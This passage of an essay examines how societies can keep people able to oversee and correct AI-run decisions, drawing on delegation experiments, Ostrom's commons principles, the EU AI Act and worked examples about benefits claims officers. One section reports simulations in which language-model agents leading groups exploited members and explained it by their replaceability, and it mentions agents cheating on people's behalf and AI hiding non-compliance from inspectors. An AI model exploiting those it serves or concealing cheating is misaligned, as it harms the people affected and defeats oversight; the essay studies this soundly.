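These agents were far simpler than current AI systems. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, explains that three of the five ready-made agents paid the same amount every round, while the other two responded to what the rest of the group had paid. Participants saw only a letter for each agent, which did not indicate whether it was generous.

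With so few groups, the advantage is uncertain. Eight of the twelve human groups succeeded, and two more successes would have raised their rate to 83 per cent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that agents work as commitment devices. A person who must choose an agent before the game can't stop contributing when she sees someone else free-ride. This commitment may not require a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier research by de Melo and colleagues, in which people behaved just as fairly when they only wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation.

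A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), gave a less favourable result. It involved 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each group had to contribute 80 in total or face a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. After the first game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game and let people reprogram their agents for it. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 a round, groups that delegated contributed more than groups that didn't, averaging about 92 in the first game and 80 in the second. They reached the target no more often, because groups that fell just short still missed it, however high the average across groups.

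When players could also pay 1 or 3, delegation made groups significantly less likely to succeed. Of the groups that played for themselves, 91 per cent succeeded in each game. People playing for themselves could see in round nine that they were a few units short and make up the difference, but an agent could do so only if its owner had thought of it beforehand.

Delegation made players' final earnings less equal in both experiments. According to Han and colleagues, most participants in the earlier experiment said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Their review also covers experiments in which delegating to machines made people more dishonest, apparently because they could let an agent cheat without telling it to. That would be a serious problem if councils used AI to report whether they had kept an agreement.

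### Should people bind themselves?

Players who used agents gave up the power to correct them during a game. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk given in February, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people should sometimes do the same in real decisions. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore an AI system's advice just when it would help them most. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would choose badly when he heard the Sirens. Himmelreich thinks decision-makers who know their own limits should likewise commit in advance to defer to AI, and that if they don't, third parties may do it for them.

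Suppose an office's software decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly. A reviewer overrides it 60 times, correcting 20 mistakes but reversing 40 correct decisions, so the office gets 930 right. It would do better without her overrides. Then a faulty update reduces the software's correct decisions to 700. If the reviewer now corrects 150 mistakes and still reverses 40 correct decisions, the office gets 810 right, compared with 700 if she didn't intervene.

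People also make the opposite error of trusting AI when they shouldn't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with questions chosen so that the AI system was almost always wrong. People who saw its advice became less willing to admit not knowing the answer, and paying them for accuracy only partly restored that willingness. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen with an AI system that was usually right. Together with Himmelreich's argument, it suggests that people are bad at telling when to trust AI, which is a reason to decide whether to trust a system by testing it rather than case by case.

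Better design might reduce the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build displays around the agent's own processing, when reviewers need displays that help them stop and think. Poor oversight with today's tools is therefore weak evidence that people could never oversee agents well. But someone who has to decide about benefits this year must use the existing tools.

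A council that binds itself, as Odysseus did, could also set terms for its release. It might promise not to override the software's individual decisions for six months, but end the promise early if the software made more than five mistakes in a monthly test on 50 claims with known answers. Software that was right 95 per cent of the time would usually get two or three wrong. After the faulty update it would get about fifteen wrong, and the council would know within a month. Someone would still have to work out the correct answers without the software, so the office would still need some skilled people, though fewer than before.

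### Good decisions and the power to change them

The council's test distinguishes the quality of decisions from people's ability to change who or what makes them. Arguments about delegation often conflate the two, but AI can improve decisions while weakening that ability. Himmelreich's argument is mainly about the quality of decisions.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* draws on the philosopher David Estlund to make the similar point that knowing more than other people doesn't give someone the right to rule them, any more than a doctor's expertise gives her the right to order patients about. The paper also discusses Joseph Raz's more permissive view, on which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people needn't understand how the authority reasons, provided they can judge its record for themselves.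 Delegation to a central bank meets that condition, and the legislature can also take the power back. The paper warns that if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, separate safeguards such as courts, audits and shutdown procedures could fail together, because they all depend on people being able to tell that something is wrong.

Detecting a problem isn't enough either. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change the system or its effects, self-control, and suitable intentions. Cheap AI audits would supply facts, but a town that read a damning audit would still lack the power if it had no one else to decide its claims.

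Suppose the town does have an alternative supplier. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examines whether the threat to leave would keep its present one honest. In the model, people form groups to share a fixed cost, and each group has a leader who makes its decisions. The fixed cost is 1, so each member of a group of three pays 0.33. Each member also loses 0.6 from giving up control, which makes it worthwhile to join a group of three but not a group of two. The leader can take 0.4 a round from any member she chooses to exploit, and that member may leave after five rounds.

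When a group of three loses a member, the leader's share of the cost rises from 0.33 to 0.5. In a group of ten, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the leader has much less to fear from a departure. With the values Mukhopadhyay and his co-authors chose, the threat of one member leaving deters exploitation only in groups of up to seven. By the same logic, a company that supplies benefits software to a hundred towns has little reason to worry about losing one.

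They then ran ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents based on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. Five simulations began with all the agents in one group and five with all of them independent. Members always found out when they were exploited and always left at the next opportunity, which should have made leaders behave well.

| | Began as one group | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
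| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100 per cent means that members collectively would have been better off alone. Exploitation persisted because leaders could recruit replacements, and some leaders gave this reason in their recorded explanations. When shown the same situations, GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, began exploiting someone in 41.8 per cent of them, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. It also cited the expected arrival of new members more often as a reason.

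The simulations involved no people and used leaders designed to be self-interested, so they don't test Davidson's proposal for AI systems that faithfully represent their users. But they do count against the idea that a right to leave is enough, because customers who are easy to replace may have to leave together to have much effect.

### If every town had a representative

Suppose each of the hundred towns has a capable AI representative that serves it faithfully and costs almost nothing. This meets Greenblatt's condition. Yet if a town asks whether to keep its claims officer, the representative should advise letting her go, because the town would gain 6.5. Every town gets the same advice, and when they all follow it, each ends up with 9 instead of 52. Aligned AI removes the danger that a representative will betray its town, but it does not solve the free-riding problem.

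The representatives could still help by negotiating. Fifteen towns might sign a contract to keep their officers on condition that all fifteen do. Each would get 12 − 10 + (15 × 0.5) = 9.5, slightly more than the 9 it gets without a contract, so none would want the deal to collapse. People could write such a contract today, but AI might make it much easier to find willing towns, agree on terms and check that everyone complied.

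Capable representatives might also make agreement harder. The 85 towns outside the contract would get 16.5 each without paying for an officer, so a shrewd representative would try to keep its town out. If all hundred towns refused to sign, hoping others would, there would be no contract.

Cheating poses a similar problem. A town gains 6.5 by secretly dismissing an officer. If the fine is 20 and inspectors catch half the towns that do this, the expected fine is 10, and the contract holds. If AI helps towns hide their cheating so well that inspectors catch only a quarter of them, the expected fine falls to 5, which is less than the gain, and the contract fails.

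Davidson expects AI to make coordination easier, at least among the few governments and companies that lead in AI, because they deal with one another repeatedly and truthful AI could warn them of a shared danger. Arguing the other side in the same notes, he says that one country might need its AI to inspect another's training data and code before relying on a promise, but the second country wouldn't give access to an AI system it hadn't verified.

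The disagreement is therefore about whether collective action gets easier or harder when every party has a capable AI representative. None of these experiments settles that, because the agents that acted for people followed simple rules, and the more capable agents didn't represent anyone. I expect AI to help most where people can check compliance directly, for instance by testing a town's claims officer on fifty files with planted mistakes. It will probably help least where the only evidence that a party has kept its word comes from that party's own AI.

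## Could Ostrom's principles protect steering capacity?

Towns that agreed to keep their claims officers would need rules about who contributes, who checks compliance, and what happens to a town that cheats. Farmers and fishers have made such rules for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities whose shared resources had lasted with others whose resources had not. No single set of rules worked everywhere, but the lasting arrangements had eight general features in common, which she called design principles.

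One of Ostrom's cases was the irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain, where farmers run their own canals. They take water in turn and elect the officials in charge of each canal. A court of these officials meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral to settle disputes. The farmer next in line is already waiting at the canal, so she will notice if her neighbour keeps the gate open too long. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort, which makes it another case of by-product provision. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes the same pattern in irrigation systems in Peru and New Mexico.

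### Evidence from 77 cases

Cox and his co-authors reviewed 91 studies of communities that managed forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems, and coded 77 cases from the most detailed studies. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it followed. They left a field blank if a study was unclear, so the totals differ from row to row. They also split three of the principles in two.

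| Principle | What it requires | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Group boundaries | The rules say who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Resource boundaries | The rules say where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Local fit | Limits on use suit the place and season | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Fair shares | People benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
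| 3. Collective choice | Most people under the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4a. Monitoring | Someone checks the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Accountable monitors | The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Disputes get a quick, cheap, local hearing | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
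| 7. Right to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested layers | Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common with each principle than without it. The association was especially strong for fair shares and accountable monitors. It was weakest for nested layers, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

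Researchers chose which cases to study, and Cox and colleagues relied on each researcher's own judgement of success. For some of the associations, causation may also run the other way, since a thriving community can more easily afford guards and courts. One study in the review found that Indian forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. The review did not test large systems. Cox and colleagues thought that several principles, including fair shares and nested layers, might work at a larger scale, but they were uncertain.

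### An association of claims officers

Suppose a country's 1,000 claims officers form an association with the councils that employ them. Its members share a pool of people who can find a wrong decision without using the software. The table applies each of Ostrom's principles first to this association and then to a whole society.

| Principle | Claims officers' association | Whole society |
|---|---|---|
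| Boundaries | A register lists qualified officers and the employers who must contribute | Everyone benefits, and no register could list everyone whose skill or effort matters |
| Local fit and fair shares | Tests use each town's rules, and councils pay according to the number of officers they employ | Courts, hospitals and tax offices need different rules, and nobody knows who gains how much |
| Collective choice | Officers and councils vote on training and tests | People vote for governments but have little say over any one rule |
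| Monitoring | Officers from other towns plant mistakes in old files and count how many each office finds | Auditors, courts and journalists each check a part |
| Graduated sanctions | A failing council pays for retraining, then a fine, and finally loses permission to automate | The institution that should punish may be the one at fault |
| Conflict resolution | A panel hears a complaint about a test within a month | Courts are often slow and expensive |
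| Right to organise | The government recognises the register | The law protects unions, associations and the press |
| Nested layers | Offices train, regions test and a national body sets the standard | Many bodies overlap, from professions to international organisations |

Valencia's boundary stops outsiders from taking water, but the association would gain nothing by stopping claimants from benefiting from accurate decisions. Its boundary would instead determine who must contribute, so it would have to include every employer that might hire a trained officer. Otherwise, a software company outside it could wait until the councils had paid for an officer's training and then offer her a higher salary.

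An office that monitored itself could choose easy files for the test. If officers from a neighbouring town planted the mistakes instead, they would have no reason to hide the office's weaknesses, unless the two towns agreed to go easy on each other. Drawing the testers by lot from all hundred towns would make such an agreement harder to keep.

Medicine, law and engineering already have professional bodies that could try rules like these. Lovett expects the worst problems in fields such as technology and financial analysis, where such bodies are less developed. He wants associations in different fields to try different combinations of the principles, observe the results and copy what works.

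### Where the fit fails

The right-hand column is less convincing. Most of its entries describe things democracies already have, so they offer little guidance on what to change. The column also omits several conditions that helped Ostrom's communities.

The lack of a clear boundary may be the least serious problem. Several critics of Ostrom's first principle have argued that communities often do without one. In the Sahel, for instance, groups of herders keep some zones for themselves, manage others jointly and negotiate access to the rest as needed. A society could likewise protect its steering capacity through many overlapping groups, provided that somebody is responsible for each part that matters.

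Steering capacity is harder to monitor without a shared measure. A Valencian farmer can see how much water is in the canal, and would complain the same week if it ran dry. In a comparison of four American oyster fisheries that Cox and colleagues cite, the two that regularly assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. No society has a comparable estimate of how many people could check its benefits software. If that number falls, good decisions from the software hide the decline, and a council that has lost its last officer able to check them may not find out for years.

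Ostrom's farmers and fishers could also see how their neighbours behaved. Ostrom (2000) explains in *Crowding out Citizenship* that many people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute as long as others do. When they can recognise one another and choose whom to work with, they end up better off than people who think only of themselves. When nobody knows who is who, the selfish do better. Ostrom therefore considers rules about information at least as important as rules that change people's payoffs. It is easier for a hundred councils to learn which of them keep their promises than it is for millions of strangers, who can't. Requiring every office to publish its test results would cost little, and it would let conscientious councils see that others were conscientious too.

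AI also weakens people's reason to cooperate. The review cites evidence that irrigation communities cooperate less when they have close links to towns and markets, and suggests that members who depend less on a shared resource take less care of it. Two critics, Singleton and Taylor, think Ostrom's successful communities worked mainly because their members were vulnerable to one another. Before the software arrived, a council that neglected its claims officers soon had a backlog, but afterwards it could neglect them without immediate consequences.

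Finally, the principles come from studies of common-pool resources, but most of steering capacity is closer to a public good. Cox and colleagues expect the two kinds of problem to need different arrangements. Farmers on a canal must agree on how much each may take, while the association must mainly get its members to contribute. The principles about fair shares, monitoring and sanctions still make sense for that purpose, but limits on use matter little outside crowded review offices.

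These failures affect a whole society much more than a profession. They are also a reason to start early, because writing rules, checking that people follow them and punishing cheats all require attention and organisation. A society that waited until it had lost most of its steering capacity would have to rebuild it with what little remained.

### Measuring the stock

Lovett proposes indicators for professions, as a research agenda rather than finished instruments. One is the share of practitioners at each level of experience who can do a task without AI. Another is how often practitioners notice plausible but wrong AI answers, which researchers can test by planting such answers. He would also compare each firm's hiring of beginners with its use of AI, to find which firms rely on others to train people.

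He predicts that unaided skill and the ability to catch errors will fall behind AI-assisted performance as people use AI more. An employer would therefore have to measure these abilities as well as AI-assisted performance. If an office's accuracy with AI rose from 90 to 97 per cent while its unaided accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent, a report that covered only accuracy with AI would miss the decline.

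A test also needs enough officers to detect a slow decline. Suppose an office's twelve officers each look for ten planted mistakes, and their true detection rate falls from 80 to 76 per cent in a year. They would find about 96 of the 120 mistakes in the first year and 91 in the second. Chance alone typically moves such a result by four or five, so nobody could be confident that anything had changed. If all 1,000 officers took the same test, they would find about 8,000 of 10,000 mistakes and then 7,600, and chance would typically account for a difference of only about 60. The association could easily detect a slow loss that no office could detect by itself, which is a practical argument for nested layers.

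"Gradual Disempowerment", the paper that introduced the idea, proposes indicators for a whole society. Its economic measures include AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems. For culture, it suggests measuring how much popular content people still create, and for politics, tracking the complexity of laws, AI's role in the courts and security services, and how much democratic procedures still influence results.

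Most of these measure how much AI does, not how well people can correct it. AI's share of income could double in a country with strong courts and a skilled civil service, while a country that used little AI might never have had much steering capacity. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. The influence of democratic procedures comes closest to steering capacity but is probably the hardest to measure.

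A society could set a minimum level of understanding instead of tracking a trend. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" for each job that involves overseeing AI, which is the least a person must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. The threshold has three parts: testing an answer beyond whether it sounds right, rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure, and recognising when to stop and pass the case to someone else. Strength in one part can't make up for weakness in another.

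People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A doctor could use AI for diagnosis, but without it she should still be able to list the plausible diagnoses, spot contradictions in a patient's records and know when to call for help. Lin and colleagues suggest tests that include records with planted errors and cases without an AI summary.

Lin and colleagues don't say how high the threshold is for any job. They argue that oversight collapses suddenly below it instead of fading, but they haven't measured this. An office of twelve might instead lose its capable people one at a time. A minimum would still be useful if the decline were gradual. The association could set a pass mark, such as finding eight of ten planted mistakes, and revise it as it learned which officers coped when the software failed.

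### Four kinds of instrument

**Limits on delegation** reserve some decisions for people. They keep staff who could refuse an order in their jobs and give them some practice in making decisions. The remedy from the knowledge-collapse model, making AI advice less precise, is a similar limit. Under all such limits, people give up some of what AI could do better, and the more they give up, the more they are tempted to evade the limits. A country that adopts strict limits when its rivals do not may also fall behind them.

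**Payment for training** deals with the loss of beginners. Suppose each trainee claims officer, like the junior analyst whose routine work AI could do, costs her employer an extra 50 a year for four years. The profession loses 100 officers a year, so it needs 400 people in training at any time, at an extra cost of 20,000 a year. A levy on employers of 20 a year for each of the 1,000 qualified officers would cover this. Employers would pay the same levy for an officer whether they had trained her or hired her already trained, and the money would reimburse those who trained people for their extra costs.

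A subsidy could still pay for trainees who spend four years approving the software's decisions. The association could avoid this by withholding half the money until the trainee passes a test without AI. Lovett prefers this kind of investment to prohibition. His ideas to test also include tax credits, grants for professional associations and voluntary credentials for people who have proven their skill without AI. Voluntary credentials would work best where customers choose who does the work, which benefits claimants can't do.

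**Practice without AI** preserves the skill of people who already have it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. It was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover a plane in trouble. The alert was advice, unlike the binding rule on recent takeoffs and landings. If claims officers worked without the software for one day a month, they would spend about 5 per cent of their working days on practice. Pilots have a stronger reason than claims officers to take practice seriously, because their own lives can depend on their skill.

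Lin and colleagues propose similar drills and describe how these can become a formality. If an employer rewards only speed, staff will give the same stock answer to every prompt that asks them to explain their reasoning. Lin and colleagues' remedies include saving such prompts for unusual or high-stakes cases and counting time spent checking as good performance. If a drill shows that staff depend entirely on the system, the researchers want the employer either to change how people work with it or to admit that nobody is really overseeing it.

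**Compulsory contribution** could follow the model of jury service. Suppose a town with 40,000 adults draws twelve of them by lot each week to examine how its institutions use AI. Over 50 weeks it would call 600 people, so each adult would serve about once in 67 years. The panels would supply attention while taking little of any one person's time, and a software company would find it hard to win over a panel that changed every week. But a week is too short to learn the housing rules, so the panels would need claims officers to explain what they were looking at.

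Professionals could owe a different kind of service, reviewing others' work in return for using AI. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes that whoever runs AI research agents should earn credits by reviewing other research and spend them to submit their own. The proposal is for scientific journals, but councils could adopt a similar rule. For example, a council could automate 1,000 claims only if its officers checked 20 decisions for other towns. Törnberg warns that credits may encourage superficial reviews and collusion or keep newcomers out, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

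| Instrument | What it mainly supplies | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on delegation | Work for people, and staff who can refuse | Staff approve files without reading them |
| Payment for training | New skilled people | Trainees never learn to work without AI |
| Practice without AI | Continued skill among current staff | Nobody replaces them when they retire |
| Compulsory contribution | Hours of independent attention | Those who serve lack the skill to judge |

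The association would need at least payment for training, to replace people who leave, and practice without AI, to keep those who stay able to do the work.

### Duties in law and in an AI company's rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

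These duties would help the benefits office once they applied to it, because a clerk who can only read out the screen would not meet them. But the duties concern the oversight of each system and don't require anyone to maintain the supply of people able to provide it, so a council could comply by hiring an officer another town had trained. Lin and colleagues also want policymakers to demand evidence that overseers can do what the law expects of them, and argue that if overseers can't, responsibility for mistakes should move to whoever designed their role.

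AI companies can write rules too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published a constitution in which it asks Claude to take care not to damage the mechanisms through which societies govern themselves, debate and make decisions, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that such seizures used to need many people to cooperate, and that a refusal by AI could provide a similar check. If Claude reliably behaved this way, it could restore some of the leverage an office loses when AI does most of the work.

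But this arrangement is weak by Ostrom's standards. The company writes the rules and can change them, and the people the rules are supposed to protect neither vote on them nor appoint the monitors. A constitution for an AI system also can't replace retired claims officers.

### When outside rules backfire

Rules can weaken the behaviour they are meant to support. Ostrom describes a survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in a part of Switzerland that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste site. Just over half of respondents (50.8 per cent) said they would accept the site in their community. When the researchers added that parliament would pay every resident substantial compensation, only 24.6 per cent said they would. The question was hypothetical, but for many respondents the money seems to have replaced a sense of duty rather than added to it.

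Economists call this crowding out. A review of 128 laboratory studies found that tangible rewards tend to reduce people's own motivation substantially. According to Frey and Jegen, whose account Ostrom adopts, an outside rule or reward reduces motivation when people feel controlled by it and can increase motivation when they feel supported by it.

Crowding out matters only if people have some motivation to lose, and experiments suggest many do. In the experiments Ostrom cites, 40 to 60 per cent of people who play once contribute something to a public good, whereas purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Contributions decline over ten rounds, but when people know they will play 20, 40 or 60 rounds, cooperation stays at about 30 to 50 per cent until shortly before the end. Many players will also pay to have a free-rider fined.

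Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis found crowding out among people who shared a real forest. In rural Colombia, they had villagers in groups of eight decide how much time to spend collecting firewood in an experiment. Some groups faced an outside rule that set a limit close to the best one for the group, and each person had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round. Other groups had no rule but could talk between rounds. People under the rule cut back at first but then took more and more, and the groups that talked earned more. The rule was too weak to deter anyone for long, but it seems to have made people think more about their own interests and less about the group's.

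Real communities have had similar experiences. In Nepal, the town of Dhulikhel banned all harvesting in a forest where villagers had traditionally gathered fallen twigs and leaf litter. The authorities paid the guards, but few people obeyed the ban and the forest was heavily harvested. In nearby Jylachitti, households paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. Cox and colleagues use the contrast to explain why monitors should answer to the people who use the resource.

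Ostrom adds in *Beyond Markets and States* that large studies of irrigation in Nepal challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do. Part of the reason is that farmers at the top of a canal often relied on those at the bottom to help repair a simple intake every year, so they had to let enough water through. A permanent concrete intake could end that dependence and leave the farmers at the bottom with less water. The better-engineered intake removed a reason to share, much as benefits software removes a council's reason to train anyone.

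But communities do not always succeed when governments leave them alone. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, says that many have governed their resources well over long periods, while others have failed to prevent overuse.

### Coercion that people have agreed to

Hardin's answer to the tragedy of the commons was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, which is closer to Ostrom's position than their reputations suggest. Valencian farmers fit Hardin's phrase because they fine one another under rules they have accepted. The ban in Dhulikhel does not, because it was coercion without agreement. Hardin and Ostrom differ mainly over how often people can create such rules without a government to impose them.

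Rules to protect steering capacity could backfire as the Colombian rule did. Suppose claims officers already test one another because they take pride in their work. A ministry then requires one test a year, designs it centrally and inspects one office in sixteen. Officers may conclude that their skill is now the ministry's responsibility, take the required test and stop testing one another. They would then practise less than they did before the rule, even though their certificates were complete.

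The danger is much smaller for the councils. A council that gains 6.5 by dismissing its officer is responding to its budget, so a levy would displace little goodwill. Volunteers and professionals are more likely to have a sense of duty that an outside rule could damage.

This suggests dividing the work. A national law could require every employer that automates claims to pay the training levy, since some would probably free-ride if it were voluntary. Officers and councils could design the tests, choose the testers and decide how to treat a first failure. The law should also give claimants a say. Otherwise, councils might set an easy test to save money, or officers might use the register to keep newcomers out and raise their own pay.
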